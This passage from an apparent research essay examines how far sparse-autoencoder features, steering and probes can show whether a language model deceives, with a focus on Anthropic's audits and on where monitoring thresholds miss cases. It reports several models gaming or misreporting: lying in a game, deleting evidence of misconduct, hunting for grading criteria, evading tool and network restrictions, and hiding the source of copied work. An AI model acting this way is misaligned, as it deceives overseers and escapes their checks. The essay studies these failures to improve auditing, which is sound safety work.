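*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) calls this effect "signal dilution". One remedy is to take each feature's highest value on any token instead of its average. In the example, that would put concealment far ahead, with a rise of 20 compared with 0.3. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) gives this some support, since it finds the most reliable signs of a concept in its most strongly activated tokens. But a single odd token can then send a harmless feature to the top.

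The published lists suggest that formatting did take up much of the space. On the research sabotage test, seven of the ten features that rose most have labels about the structure of documents, data or code, such as "Colons after JSON field names in schemas". On the random chat questions, nearly all the labels are about the markers and openings of messages.

Anthropic's SAE covered only the middle layer, which was a reasonable place to look. Vetter and colleagues compared several layers in most of their models and found the clearest safety-related patterns in the middle ones. Features for prompt structure dominated the early layers, and features for output structure dominated the later ones.

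### Labels and missing features

Even if a relevant feature reached the top of a list, its label might not show that it was relevant. The feature that rose most on the financial crime test is labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", and it is also in the top ten for blackmail and research sabotage. Tests about financial crime presumably contain little sexual content, so the label probably describes only part of what the feature represents. A person chose this label to replace the automatic one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a public SAE, as well as difficulty telling apart features on similar themes.

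Labels about deception may be especially unreliable. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (*The Secret Agenda*, 2025) had 38 models play a game where lying about their secret role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. Using a public set of SAEs, they found that features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies they examined, while a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The study was small and the researchers call its results preliminary, but it suggests that Anthropic was wise to look for secrecy as well as deception.

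The dictionary may also have no feature for the relevant kind of deception, which is more likely if the dictionary is small. Anthropic did not give the dictionary size in the white-box section of the Sonnet 4.5 card. The highest feature number in that section is 1016802, so if the numbers run consecutively, the dictionary has more than a million features and could have several times that many.

Anthropic also made a comparison that needs no dictionary or labels. It took the final model's score for each possible next token and added the change from an earlier model's score. For example, a token that scored 3 in the earlier model and 5 in the final one would score 7. Sampling from these scores exaggerates whatever training changed, which can bring out rare behaviour. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and was blunter with users. Anthropic reported no deceptive behaviour from the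 amplified model, which is mildly reassuring, but the company described only the most notable effects.

### The same search on models known to be misaligned

Researchers have used this kind of ranking on models they had deliberately made misaligned. Their results give a rough idea of what Anthropic's search could have found.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that misbehaved broadly after fine-tuning on incorrect advice or insecure code. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, also trained on the middle layer, and ranked the features by their average increase in activation over 44 prompts that elicited the misbehaviour. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

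Those ten features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase. An auditor who read only the first ten labels would have found only one of them, a feature for toxic characters.

The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their method had an unfair advantage because they already had prompts that exposed the problem. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic character feature fell to 58th, and two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. For Sonnet 4.5, nobody knew which prompts would bring out strategic deception, if there was any.

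Vetter and colleagues applied the method to four open models, which gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice. The researchers read the top 200 features for each subject. Most had nothing to do with alignment, and a feature's rank did not predict how much steering with it affected behaviour. However, features for manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks rose in all four models.

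This is probably the best reason to give Anthropic's negative finding some weight. If post-training had made Sonnet 4.5 broadly and strongly misaligned, features with worrying labels would probably have appeared among the first few hundred. We can be much less confident that the search would have found subtle or rare deception. The comparison in the open models was also easier, because both models in each pair had been fine-tuned on the same subject, one on good answers and the other on harmful ones, so changes in topic and format largely cancelled out. Anthropic compared two points in a long training process, so features for everything else that changed could fill the top of the list.

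### What the steering experiments add

Alongside its negative finding, Anthropic cited its experiments on suppressing the model's recognition of tests. The researchers tried 14 directions on the 100 honeypot prompts. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of opposing prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The highest rate of misaligned actions was the 8 or 9% mentioned earlier, but most directions produced between 0 and 5%. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions and reduced mentions of tests by less, so the effect is unlikely to come from disturbing the model in general.

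The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% is less informative. If both rates come from 100 prompts, the gap is two or three actions, and chance could easily produce a gap of four. The evidence from other datasets is stronger. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the steered model misbehaved at most a few times, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so over 40% of the time. On the financial crime test, the steered model did not misbehave at all.

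The statement is about deception, but these results only measure how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic suspects that recognizing a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. The increase in misaligned actions fits that explanation, but it also fits deception, because a model that behaved well to fool its testers would also behave worse once it stopped recognizing tests.

The misbehaviour was mostly compliance, which favours the benign explanation. The steered model also didn't always hide what it was doing. In one multi-turn audit, it trained a model on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and openly wrote that this broke the rules.

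One honeypot result is harder to interpret. The steered model deleted files that would have exposed its misconduct in an upcoming compliance check. Anthropic noted that the model did not reason about the deletion in its output, and suggested that the model might have been taking whatever actions seemed natural in the scenario, or that steering had degraded its reasoning. Both explanations are plausible, but a deceptive model might well behave the same way.

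Mowshowitz also says that steering may have disrupted the model's thinking. His more serious objection is that weakening a model's recognition of tests may only make it unsure whether it is being tested, and it could behave quite differently if it were confident that it was not. If so, the steering experiments do not cover the case that matters most.

Anthropic and Mowshowitz also disagree about an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often than the final model but was affected more by steering. On the honeypots, its rate of misaligned actions sometimes exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that later training had improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognizing tests. Mowshowitz accepts this but thinks it matters more that the earlier snapshot may have recognized tests at least as well as the final model and been less willing to mention them.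 UK AI Security Institute results give this some support. When asked directly whether a situation was a test, a Sonnet 4.5 snapshot did about as well as older models, although it raised the possibility unprompted far more often.

The honeypots were also very similar to scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. The unsteered model's perfect record on them may therefore show that it had learned to handle this kind of scenario, and be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Hua argues in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that developers should not train on synthetic honeypots that they also use as tests, and welcomes Anthropic's decision to stop doing so for Opus 4.5. Steering Opus 4.5 made it mention tests less often but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua guesses that this model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well, which would fit Anthropic's benign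 explanation of the Sonnet results.

Hua and colleagues also trained models to behave differently in tests and in deployment, and used steering to bring out the deployment behaviour. This is some reason to think that steering could expose a model that misbehaves only in deployment, although one that learned to do this by itself might be harder to expose.

The steering experiments support the benign explanation moderately well for the scenarios Anthropic tested. They are less informative about a hidden goal that the model had no chance to pursue in those scenarios.

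### How fair the wording is

Anthropic explicitly hedged its negative finding about features in the same sentence that reported it. It also stated the layer, the kind of snapshots, the datasets, the averaging and the source of the labels, so an outsider can work out most of the weaknesses described above. The main omissions are the dictionary size, how far down the lists the researchers read, and what would have counted as deception-related. Few other negative findings in Anthropic's cards include this much detail.

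The sentence about features is a fair report of what the researchers saw, but the sentence before it is a claim about the whole model. "No evidence that the model engages in sophisticated strategic deception" is literally true if the researchers saw no such evidence in any of their work, but many readers will think they ran a search that would probably have found deception. Naming the ranking and the two snapshots would have kept the sentence just as true and made it much harder to misread.

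The hedge is frank but also slightly misleading. "Far from airtight" suggests a search that generally works but has some gaps. This search would probably have missed a subtle deceptive strategy that the model used on only a few tokens or had already learned by the early snapshot.

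## How dictionary size decides whether a feature can be found

Suppose an auditor reads every label in an SAE's dictionary and reports that the model has no deception feature. The claim is incomplete until the auditor names the dictionary, because another SAE trained on the same activations might well contain such a feature. The two SAEs might differ in the number of features the researchers chose, or only in their random starting values. Anthropic's negative finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5 is incomplete in this way because Anthropic didn't report a dictionary size with it.

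### Feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a very small language model. Some of the model's text was in base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 features had a single base64 feature, which seemed to be active on all such strings. With 4,096 features, three features covered the same strings. One was mostly active on letters and another on digits. The third was hard to interpret until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it was active on those containing readable text. With 16,384 features, there were many more base64 features.

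This is feature splitting, and it means that a larger dictionary can lose some features as well as gain others. With 512 features, the dictionary has a single feature for base64 in general. With 4,096, it no longer has that feature, but it has one for base64 strings that contain readable text, which the smaller dictionary lacks.

The same thing happens in large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If deception splits the same way, a large dictionary might have one feature for forged invoices and another for cover stories in spy novels, but none that a labeller would simply call "deception".

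The narrower features are not necessarily finer concepts that the model uses, because splitting can lower the training loss even when there is nothing finer to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues that shows this. The data came from two sources, each a round cloud of random points, so an ideal dictionary would have had two features. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two.

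### Feature absorption

Splitting is fairly harmless if the auditor notices all the pieces. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature is still in the dictionary with a convincing label, but it doesn't activate on some of the cases it appears to cover.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this using a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. One SAE for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B had a feature, number 6510, that looked like a detector for words starting with S. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed words with false alarms. But it was inactive on "short", which the model could spell and a simple probe for S classified correctly.

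Another feature, 1085, was active on "short" in its various spellings. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the S probe, but it activated about five times as strongly on this word as the main feature usually did, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers set feature 1085 to zero, the model's score for the correct letter fell sharply compared with the other letters. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect. The feature therefore carried the first-letter information, although a labeller would reasonably have named it after the word "short".

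A made-up example shows how this could affect an audit. The activations have two dimensions. An ordinary false statement gives the vector (1, 0), and a false statement made to a safety evaluator gives (1, 1). The dictionary has room for two features, and the sparsity penalty's coefficient, λ, is 0.1. Both dictionaries below reconstruct both vectors perfectly.

| Directions in the dictionary | Features active on (1, 0) | Features active on (1, 1) | Penalty on (1, 1) |
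|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | General at 1 | General at 1, specific at 1 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | General at 1 | Specific at 1.41 | 0.14 |

The second dictionary has a lower training loss, so training favours it. The SAE can keep the general feature at zero on (1, 1) by using weights of (1, −1). The feature's strength is then 1 on an ordinary false statement and 1 − 1 = 0 on one made to an evaluator.

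Suppose one false statement in a hundred is made to an evaluator. The general feature activates on the other 99, so it would pass almost any spot check and get the label "false statements", even though it misses every case the auditor cares about. Those cases do activate the specific feature, but a labeller who saw that all its examples involved evaluators might well call it "safety evaluations".

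Absorption is often less tidy in practice. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard SAE tests, describes features that miss an arbitrary 5% or so of their cases, and others that are weaker than they should be where a narrower feature makes up the difference. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35% in that work. Those figures come only from first-letter spelling, so they can't be taken as the rate for deception. But the spelling task was favourable to the SAE, because the researchers knew the correct answer for every word, and they would have no such list for a model's private intentions.

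### Why optimal dictionaries split hierarchies

Better training would not necessarily solve this problem. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that a dictionary that no small change can improve cannot contain a feature that is active only when another feature is active.

Dorrell's example is a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature. Let L be the strength of the labrador feature on a token, m its average strength over all tokens, and θ the angle between the two directions. For the pair to be stable, the number −cos θ has to lie within the range of values that

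(L − m) / m

takes on the tokens where the dog feature is inactive. If the two features were unrelated, L would vary widely on those tokens and the condition would be easy to meet. But every labrador is a dog. Whenever the dog feature is inactive, L is zero and the expression equals −1, so cos θ must equal 1. The two directions then have to be identical, which means that the dictionary has only one feature after all.

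An SAE can avoid this overlap by splitting, which replaces the "dog" feature with a separate feature for each breed, or by absorption, which keeps a "dog" feature that is active only on dogs without a feature of their own. An auditor may want a general feature that is active on every kind of deception, alongside narrower features for particular kinds, but the training objective penalizes a dictionary with that overlap.

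In theory, a sufficiently large dictionary would generally be closer to a list of examples than to a list of concepts. Suppose that two features with strengths a and b together reconstruct an activation vector. A single feature pointing in that vector's direction can reconstruct it with a strength of at most a + b, because a straight line is the shortest path between two points. With unlimited room, training can always lower the penalty in this way until each data point has its own feature, though some data may need far fewer features.

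Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of web text used for training. The same SAE did violate the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature was active on islands and beaches in web text but on nested indentation in code. This matters for audits because a developer may train an SAE on one kind of text and then use it to search for misbehaviour in long coding sessions, where its features and their labels may not fit.

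The theory describes an idealized dictionary, its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and some newer SAEs are trained with a different objective. The theory still explains why Chanin and colleagues could not eliminate absorption by changing the size or sparsity of their SAEs.

### What larger dictionaries add

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small dictionaries are just less detailed versions of large ones. If they were, an auditor could use any size and allow for the missing detail. In the paper, a canonical set is a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

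"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Its method, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs activations more accurately, the feature has added new information. If accuracy gets worse, the smaller SAE already contained that information, which is now counted twice. In that case, the researchers replace the related features in the smaller SAE with the new one.

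There were too many combinations to test, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that match and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, they counted a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 counted as new compared with the 768 in the smallest.

One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The researchers then compared reconstruction errors on text with and without the phrase:

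| SAE | Error where "make sure" is inactive | Error where it is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 features | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 features | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

The smaller SAE's error rose by twice as much, and the pattern was similar across all 657 features. This suggests that the smaller SAE had lost some of the information, not just spread it over other features. An auditor who searched its labels for "make sure" would have found nothing, but would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-2 doesn't represent the phrase.

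The other features in larger SAEs mostly represented information that the smaller SAE already captured, but divided it differently. Some came from splitting, while others seemed to combine several features from the smaller SAE. The researchers explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have features for three colours and three shapes, and describe a blue square with two active features. A larger one has room for a feature for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one. This makes the description sparser, but the larger dictionary no longer has a separate feature for "blue".

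To check whether real features are combinations of this kind, the researchers trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of their large dictionaries instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to describe each direction. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a 3,072-feature SAE they had trained directly on the model.

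"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features. The small dictionaries were incomplete, and the features in the large ones were often not atomic, meaning they could be broken down further. Reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 features, with no sign of a size at which the list would be complete. The paper recommends that researchers try several sizes and choose whichever suits the task.

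I think the evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomic features. (Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction.)

The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. As Shi and colleagues point out, the researchers also tested it only on the directions and did not check activations or intervene on the model. "Einstein" may therefore be a single unit in GPT-2 even though its direction can be written as a sum. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

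### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They then matched the features of the two SAEs as closely as possible, and counted a match as a shared feature if the weights that detect it and its dictionary direction both had a similarity of at least 0.7.

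The two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of about 32,000 features, while the two for Meta's larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of about 131,000. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and the features found in only one run were the ones active least often.

Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in the other run activated on characters inside longer words. An auditor looking for the citation feature would have reported a positive or negative finding depending on the random seed.

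Other results are more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds, and Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of features in two SAEs with 3,072 features each. Those dictionaries were much smaller, and the 94% figure comes from a looser test that compares only dictionary directions. Paulo and Belrose found that the type of SAE also matters, since SAEs with the sparsity penalty described earlier were more stable than those that cap the number of active features.

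*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial explanation. In its experiments, the features that reappeared across seeds accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable features had little effect individually and were mostly active on rare surface details of the text, but groups of them lay in the same small region of activation space across seeds. For instance, two SAEs may learn the same plane but represent it with different pairs of directions.

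This makes a missing feature less alarming in general, since most of what one run lacks seems to be minor. It is less reassuring for an auditor looking for something rare, because a feature for an unusual kind of deception would also be active on very few tokens. Labels belong to individual features, so a stable plane doesn't help an auditor who reads labels.

### How rare a concept can be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. To see what decides whether a concept gets a feature, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data.

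The common concepts nearly always had a feature and the rare ones usually did not. The point at which a concept had an even chance was close to one divided by the number of alive features, meaning features that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the SAE | Share that were dead | Alive features | Even chance of a feature at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 mention in 1 million tokens |
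| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 mention in 12 million tokens |

The measured frequencies were slightly lower than the rule predicts in all three cases, so the rule is a little pessimistic. The researchers concluded that a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

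Suppose a model represents the idea of hiding its own goal from its developers on one token in 100 million. By this rule, an SAE would need about 100 million alive features to have an even chance of containing a feature dedicated to that idea, roughly eight times as many as the largest SAE had. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data. If each concept has to appear in the training data a fixed number of times, the data has to grow in proportion to the features, so eight times the features would take about 8 × 8 = 64 times the compute.

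By this rule, Anthropic's SAE for Claude Opus 4.5 would have only a 50% chance of having a feature for something mentioned about once in 3 million tokens, even if none of its features were dead. This is a rough guess, because the rule comes from single words in one 2024 model and may not apply to a newer one.

The word "deception" and stories about liars are common, so a dictionary of a few million features will probably contain one labelled as deception. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. The dictionary may still lack a feature for the model's own deception of its testers, because such deception could be far rarer in the SAE's training data.

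A concept without its own feature can still be present in a combination of others. In the researchers' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but an auditor would have to think of checking that combination. If auditors could also add 1,000 tokens of the relevant kind to every billion tokens of training data, the concept would appear once in a million tokens, often enough for the smallest SAE in the table to learn a feature for it. But Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in the model's own training data mattered. Auditors would also first need examples of the behaviour they are trying to find.

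Later work broadly supports the link with rarity. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs recovered frequent features better than rare ones in artificial data where the true features were known. They also describe experiments on models that play board games, in which SAEs with 8,192 features captured more known facts about the board than SAEs with 4,096, although the usual quality measures did not distinguish between the two sizes. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is large enough.

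### When a probe merges two representations

The limits so far come from experiments and from the mathematics of SAE training. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a more general result that applies to any tool that reads a model's activations. Let s₁ and s₂ be two inputs, φ(s) the model's activations on an input, and p the reading that the tool takes from them. Then:

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

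A tool always gives the same reading for the same activations, so if two readings differ, the activations must differ too. But the tool may also give the same reading for different activations. A negative result therefore proves absence only if the tool gives a different reading for every different set of activations the model can produce.

In the earlier example with false statements, a probe that reads only the first number gives 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 1). An auditor cannot use it to determine whether the model distinguishes evaluators from other people, even though the activations differ between the two groups.

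Real SAEs lose information too. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active in each of the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the activation vector has 4,000 numbers, the strengths of 300 active features can depend on at most 300 independent directions. A small change in any of the other 3,700 directions doesn't affect those strengths unless it activates another feature. Researchers could avoid the loss by keeping the reconstruction error as well as the features, because together they determine the original vector exactly. But the error has no labels, so keeping it would satisfy the theorem without helping an auditor understand what the error contains.

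The theorem is close to a truism, and it rules out less than it may seem to. It concerns proof, which auditors rarely need, because a method that sometimes fails still provides useful evidence. The theorem also does not cover whether the model uses a distinction.

### Three ways to read a negative finding

These results are consistent with different views of what an SAE feature is, and a sentence such as "we found no feature for deceiving evaluators" means something different under each.

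A realist thinks that the model has its own units and that an SAE finds them imperfectly. Bricken and colleagues came close to this view when they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return "some idealized set of features", although they stayed neutral on whether models are really made of features. For a realist, a sentence reporting that no feature was found is fallible evidence that the model lacks the unit. To support that inference, a developer would need to show that the dictionary's features correspond to units the model uses, and estimate how often the search finds a unit that is there. The conjecture looks weaker now, because Dorrell's result suggests that an unlimited dictionary could end up with a feature for every data point. A realist could reply that the true units are the stable regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found, but then a developer who searches through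 individual labels is examining the wrong objects.

For a perspectival realist, the sentence states a fact about the model, but only relative to a stated dictionary. On this view, the small model in the base64 experiment had one base64 feature under a dictionary of 512 and three under a dictionary of 4,096, and both counts are correct. Dorrell similarly describes observations as "filtered through the tools we use". The developer would have to identify the dictionary precisely enough for someone else to repeat the search, and should keep that qualification in the summary.

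An instrumentalist makes no claim about the model's units and treats the SAE as a tool that may or may not be useful. Paulo and Belrose lean this way when they call a set of SAE features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". On this view, a negative finding means that the SAE turned up nothing useful for the task. A published finding would need to include how well the SAE does on similar tasks and how it compares with simpler methods. The SAE may compare poorly, since Shi and colleagues cite tests in which classifiers built on SAE features did worse on average than ordinary probes, whether the data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data.

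The perspectival reading best fits the evidence on dictionary size and random seeds, and it is the most a developer can claim from a single dictionary. A safety argument usually needs the realist reading, because a reader worried about deception wants to know about the model, not one dictionary. It is a mistake to run an experiment that supports only the perspectival claim and then write the realist conclusion.

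### Does this make every negative finding empty?

Failing to find a feature is evidence against the feature's presence whenever the search would have been more likely to find it if it were there. This holds even if a different dictionary could always contain the missing feature. Developers can improve the chance that a search finds a feature that is present, and they don't need a perfect dictionary to do so.

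One way to check a negative result is to repeat the search with several seeds. Suppose a concept gets a recognizable feature in 40% of training runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that five in a row all miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so five negative results would be quite informative. But if the concept is so rare that each run has only a 2% chance of a recognizable feature, all five will miss it about 90% of the time, and their agreement is very weak evidence. Agreement between searches is only as informative as the searches are varied. Mahran proves a related result, that an extra observer adds discriminating power only if it distinguishes some pair of inputs that none of the others can.

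Searching dictionaries of different sizes is therefore more useful than repeating one size. A small dictionary may have a general feature that a larger one has split up, and a large dictionary may have room for rarer concepts. In the base64 example, an auditor who used dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 features would have found both the general feature and the one for readable text. Searching several layers also helps when a concept is easy to read in only some of them. If none of these searches finds the feature, the choice of dictionary is a less likely explanation, and the claim that the model lacks the feature is stronger.

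A probe for the named concept is often an even better test, because it does not depend on the SAE having a feature for the concept. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE feature matched their probes at identifying first letters, and a probe showed that the missing information about "short" was still there. Auditors can also use a probe to search the dictionary for features that point partly in its direction, whatever their labels. That could expose a deception feature mislabelled "safety evaluations".

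The main weakness of probes here is that they need labelled examples. Researchers can easily collect lies that a model was instructed to tell, but a probe built from those may not recognize a lie that the model tells without instruction. If a probe built from many varied examples does no better than chance on new ones, that is fairly good evidence that a simple classifier cannot detect the concept at that layer. This outcome is unlikely for deception in general, because language models are trained on so much text about lying. The probe will probably work, and the auditor will then have to decide how strong a reading on the model's own transcripts should count as a finding.

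## Alarm thresholds and inactive features

In its work on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored training transcripts for unusually strong feature activity, so it did not flag any transcript below the alarm threshold. It also examined a few episodes closely, and in one it took the inactivity of certain features as evidence that the model had made an honest mistake. Either practice can produce a false negative, even if the dictionary contains the right feature.

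### How Anthropic monitored training transcripts

Anthropic started with a list of concepts that included reward hacking (getting a good score by unintended means), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of evaluation, and distress. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for these concepts, and researchers used the pairs to identify the matching SAE features. A pair might consist of an agent's report that hides a mistake and a similar report that admits it. Like searching with a probe, this method can find features regardless of their labels. But texts written to illustrate deception tend to show typical cases, so the chosen feature may be inactive on unusual ones.

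The researchers later added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts. This helps with problems someone has already found, but a concept nobody thought of gets onto the list only after someone finds it with another method.

Anthropic then periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if this peak was higher than about 99% of the peaks in a calibration set. Using the peak avoids the dilution that weakened the Sonnet 4.5 ranking.

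A Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed clusters where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. It then filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the most concerning clusters.

The pipeline did find a transcript in which a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work. The model eventually found them. In another transcript, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran commands from there. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active while it did this.

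A third alarm is harder to classify. The model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. The workaround was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions it internally represents as moral.

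Anthropic offered these cases as evidence that white-box monitoring can be useful, and did not claim that the unflagged transcripts were free of problems. It gave no figures for how many transcripts it sampled, flagged or reviewed by hand, so readers can learn what kinds of problem the monitoring detects but not how common they are. It did publish rates for a separate review of training behaviour, based on summaries of several hundred thousand transcripts. For example, attempts to get round network restrictions appeared in about 0.05% of training episodes.

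### What an unflagged transcript shows

If a sampled transcript raised no alarm, every monitored feature stayed below its threshold, a level that few examples in the calibration set exceed. This makes some kinds of misbehaviour less likely, but the features may still have been active below the threshold, and the result covers only the concepts on the list.

A percentile threshold detects what is unusual compared with the calibration set, so its results depend heavily on what that set contains. Suppose that 3% of the calibration transcripts contain a certain kind of deception, and that the deception feature is more active in them than in any others. Two thirds of these transcripts would fall below a threshold set at the top 1%, so about two thirds of similar transcripts from later training would go unflagged. Anthropic did not describe what its calibration set contained.

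The threshold is much less of a problem for rare behaviour. Attempts to get round network restrictions occurred in 0.05% of episodes, and a 1% limit would allow for twenty times as many cases. The monitoring would catch nearly all of the attempts, provided that the feature was more active on them than on most harmless text.

That condition may be hard to meet, because harmless transcripts can also reach high peaks. If Anthropic set a separate threshold for each of 50 features, each exceeded by 1% of ordinary transcripts, and the features were independent, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Longer transcripts are also more likely to exceed a threshold by chance. If 1,000 tokens of harmless text have a 1% chance of exceeding one, 20,000 tokens have about an 18% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer would need automated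 filters before human review, and why those filters might have to discard most of the transcripts they receive.

The filters can also discard real problems. Anthropic had good reason to remove fiction, but a model can mistake a real situation for a fictional one. Anthropic later found cases where an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 took an unauthorized action while its internal state suggested that it thought the environment was fake. A filter that looks for signs of fiction might remove these transcripts.

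Two later cards give some idea of what a fixed list leaves out. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the same monitoring and 99th-percentile threshold, but also worked in the opposite direction, starting from transcripts already flagged for concerning behaviour. It gave a Claude-based investigator several tools for examining them, including a search over every feature active in a transcript.

The most notable pattern was "knowing dishonesty". When a user asked about a missing image, the model made up a description. A "missing attachment" feature was active in its reasoning, although the text never mentioned that the image was missing. In another case, a "not legitimate" feature was active as the model gave up a correct claim because the user had objected. The "missing attachment" feature was better evidence of dishonesty here than many features with more alarming labels would be, though few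 people would include it in a list of dangerous concepts.

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the SAE features with trained probes and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking. A coding agent had found the finished solution in the project's history and copied from it, then presented the result to the user without mentioning the source. The task didn't forbid looking at the history, so the agent's main fault was failing to disclose where the solution came from.

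Probes for reward hacking were also running, but Anthropic did not report whether they flagged this transcript. If they didn't, the monitoring had a gap, and the case shows the value of running many varied probes, since a probe for one concept can happen to detect another. A developer cannot rely on such chance detections when it reports that its monitoring found nothing.

### How small losses add up

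A case of deception has to pass every stage of the monitoring before a person recognises it. Suppose that a sampled transcript contains a real case, and that the stages have these detection rates:

| Stage | Share of remaining cases that pass | Share of all cases left |
|---|---|---|
| A concept on the list covers the behaviour | 0.9 | 90% |
| The chosen feature is active on this case | 0.7 | 63% |
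| Its peak exceeds the threshold | 0.6 | 38% |
| The case survives the automated filters | 0.9 | 34% |
| A reviewer recognises the problem | 0.9 | 31% |

The last column comes from multiplying the rates:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.31

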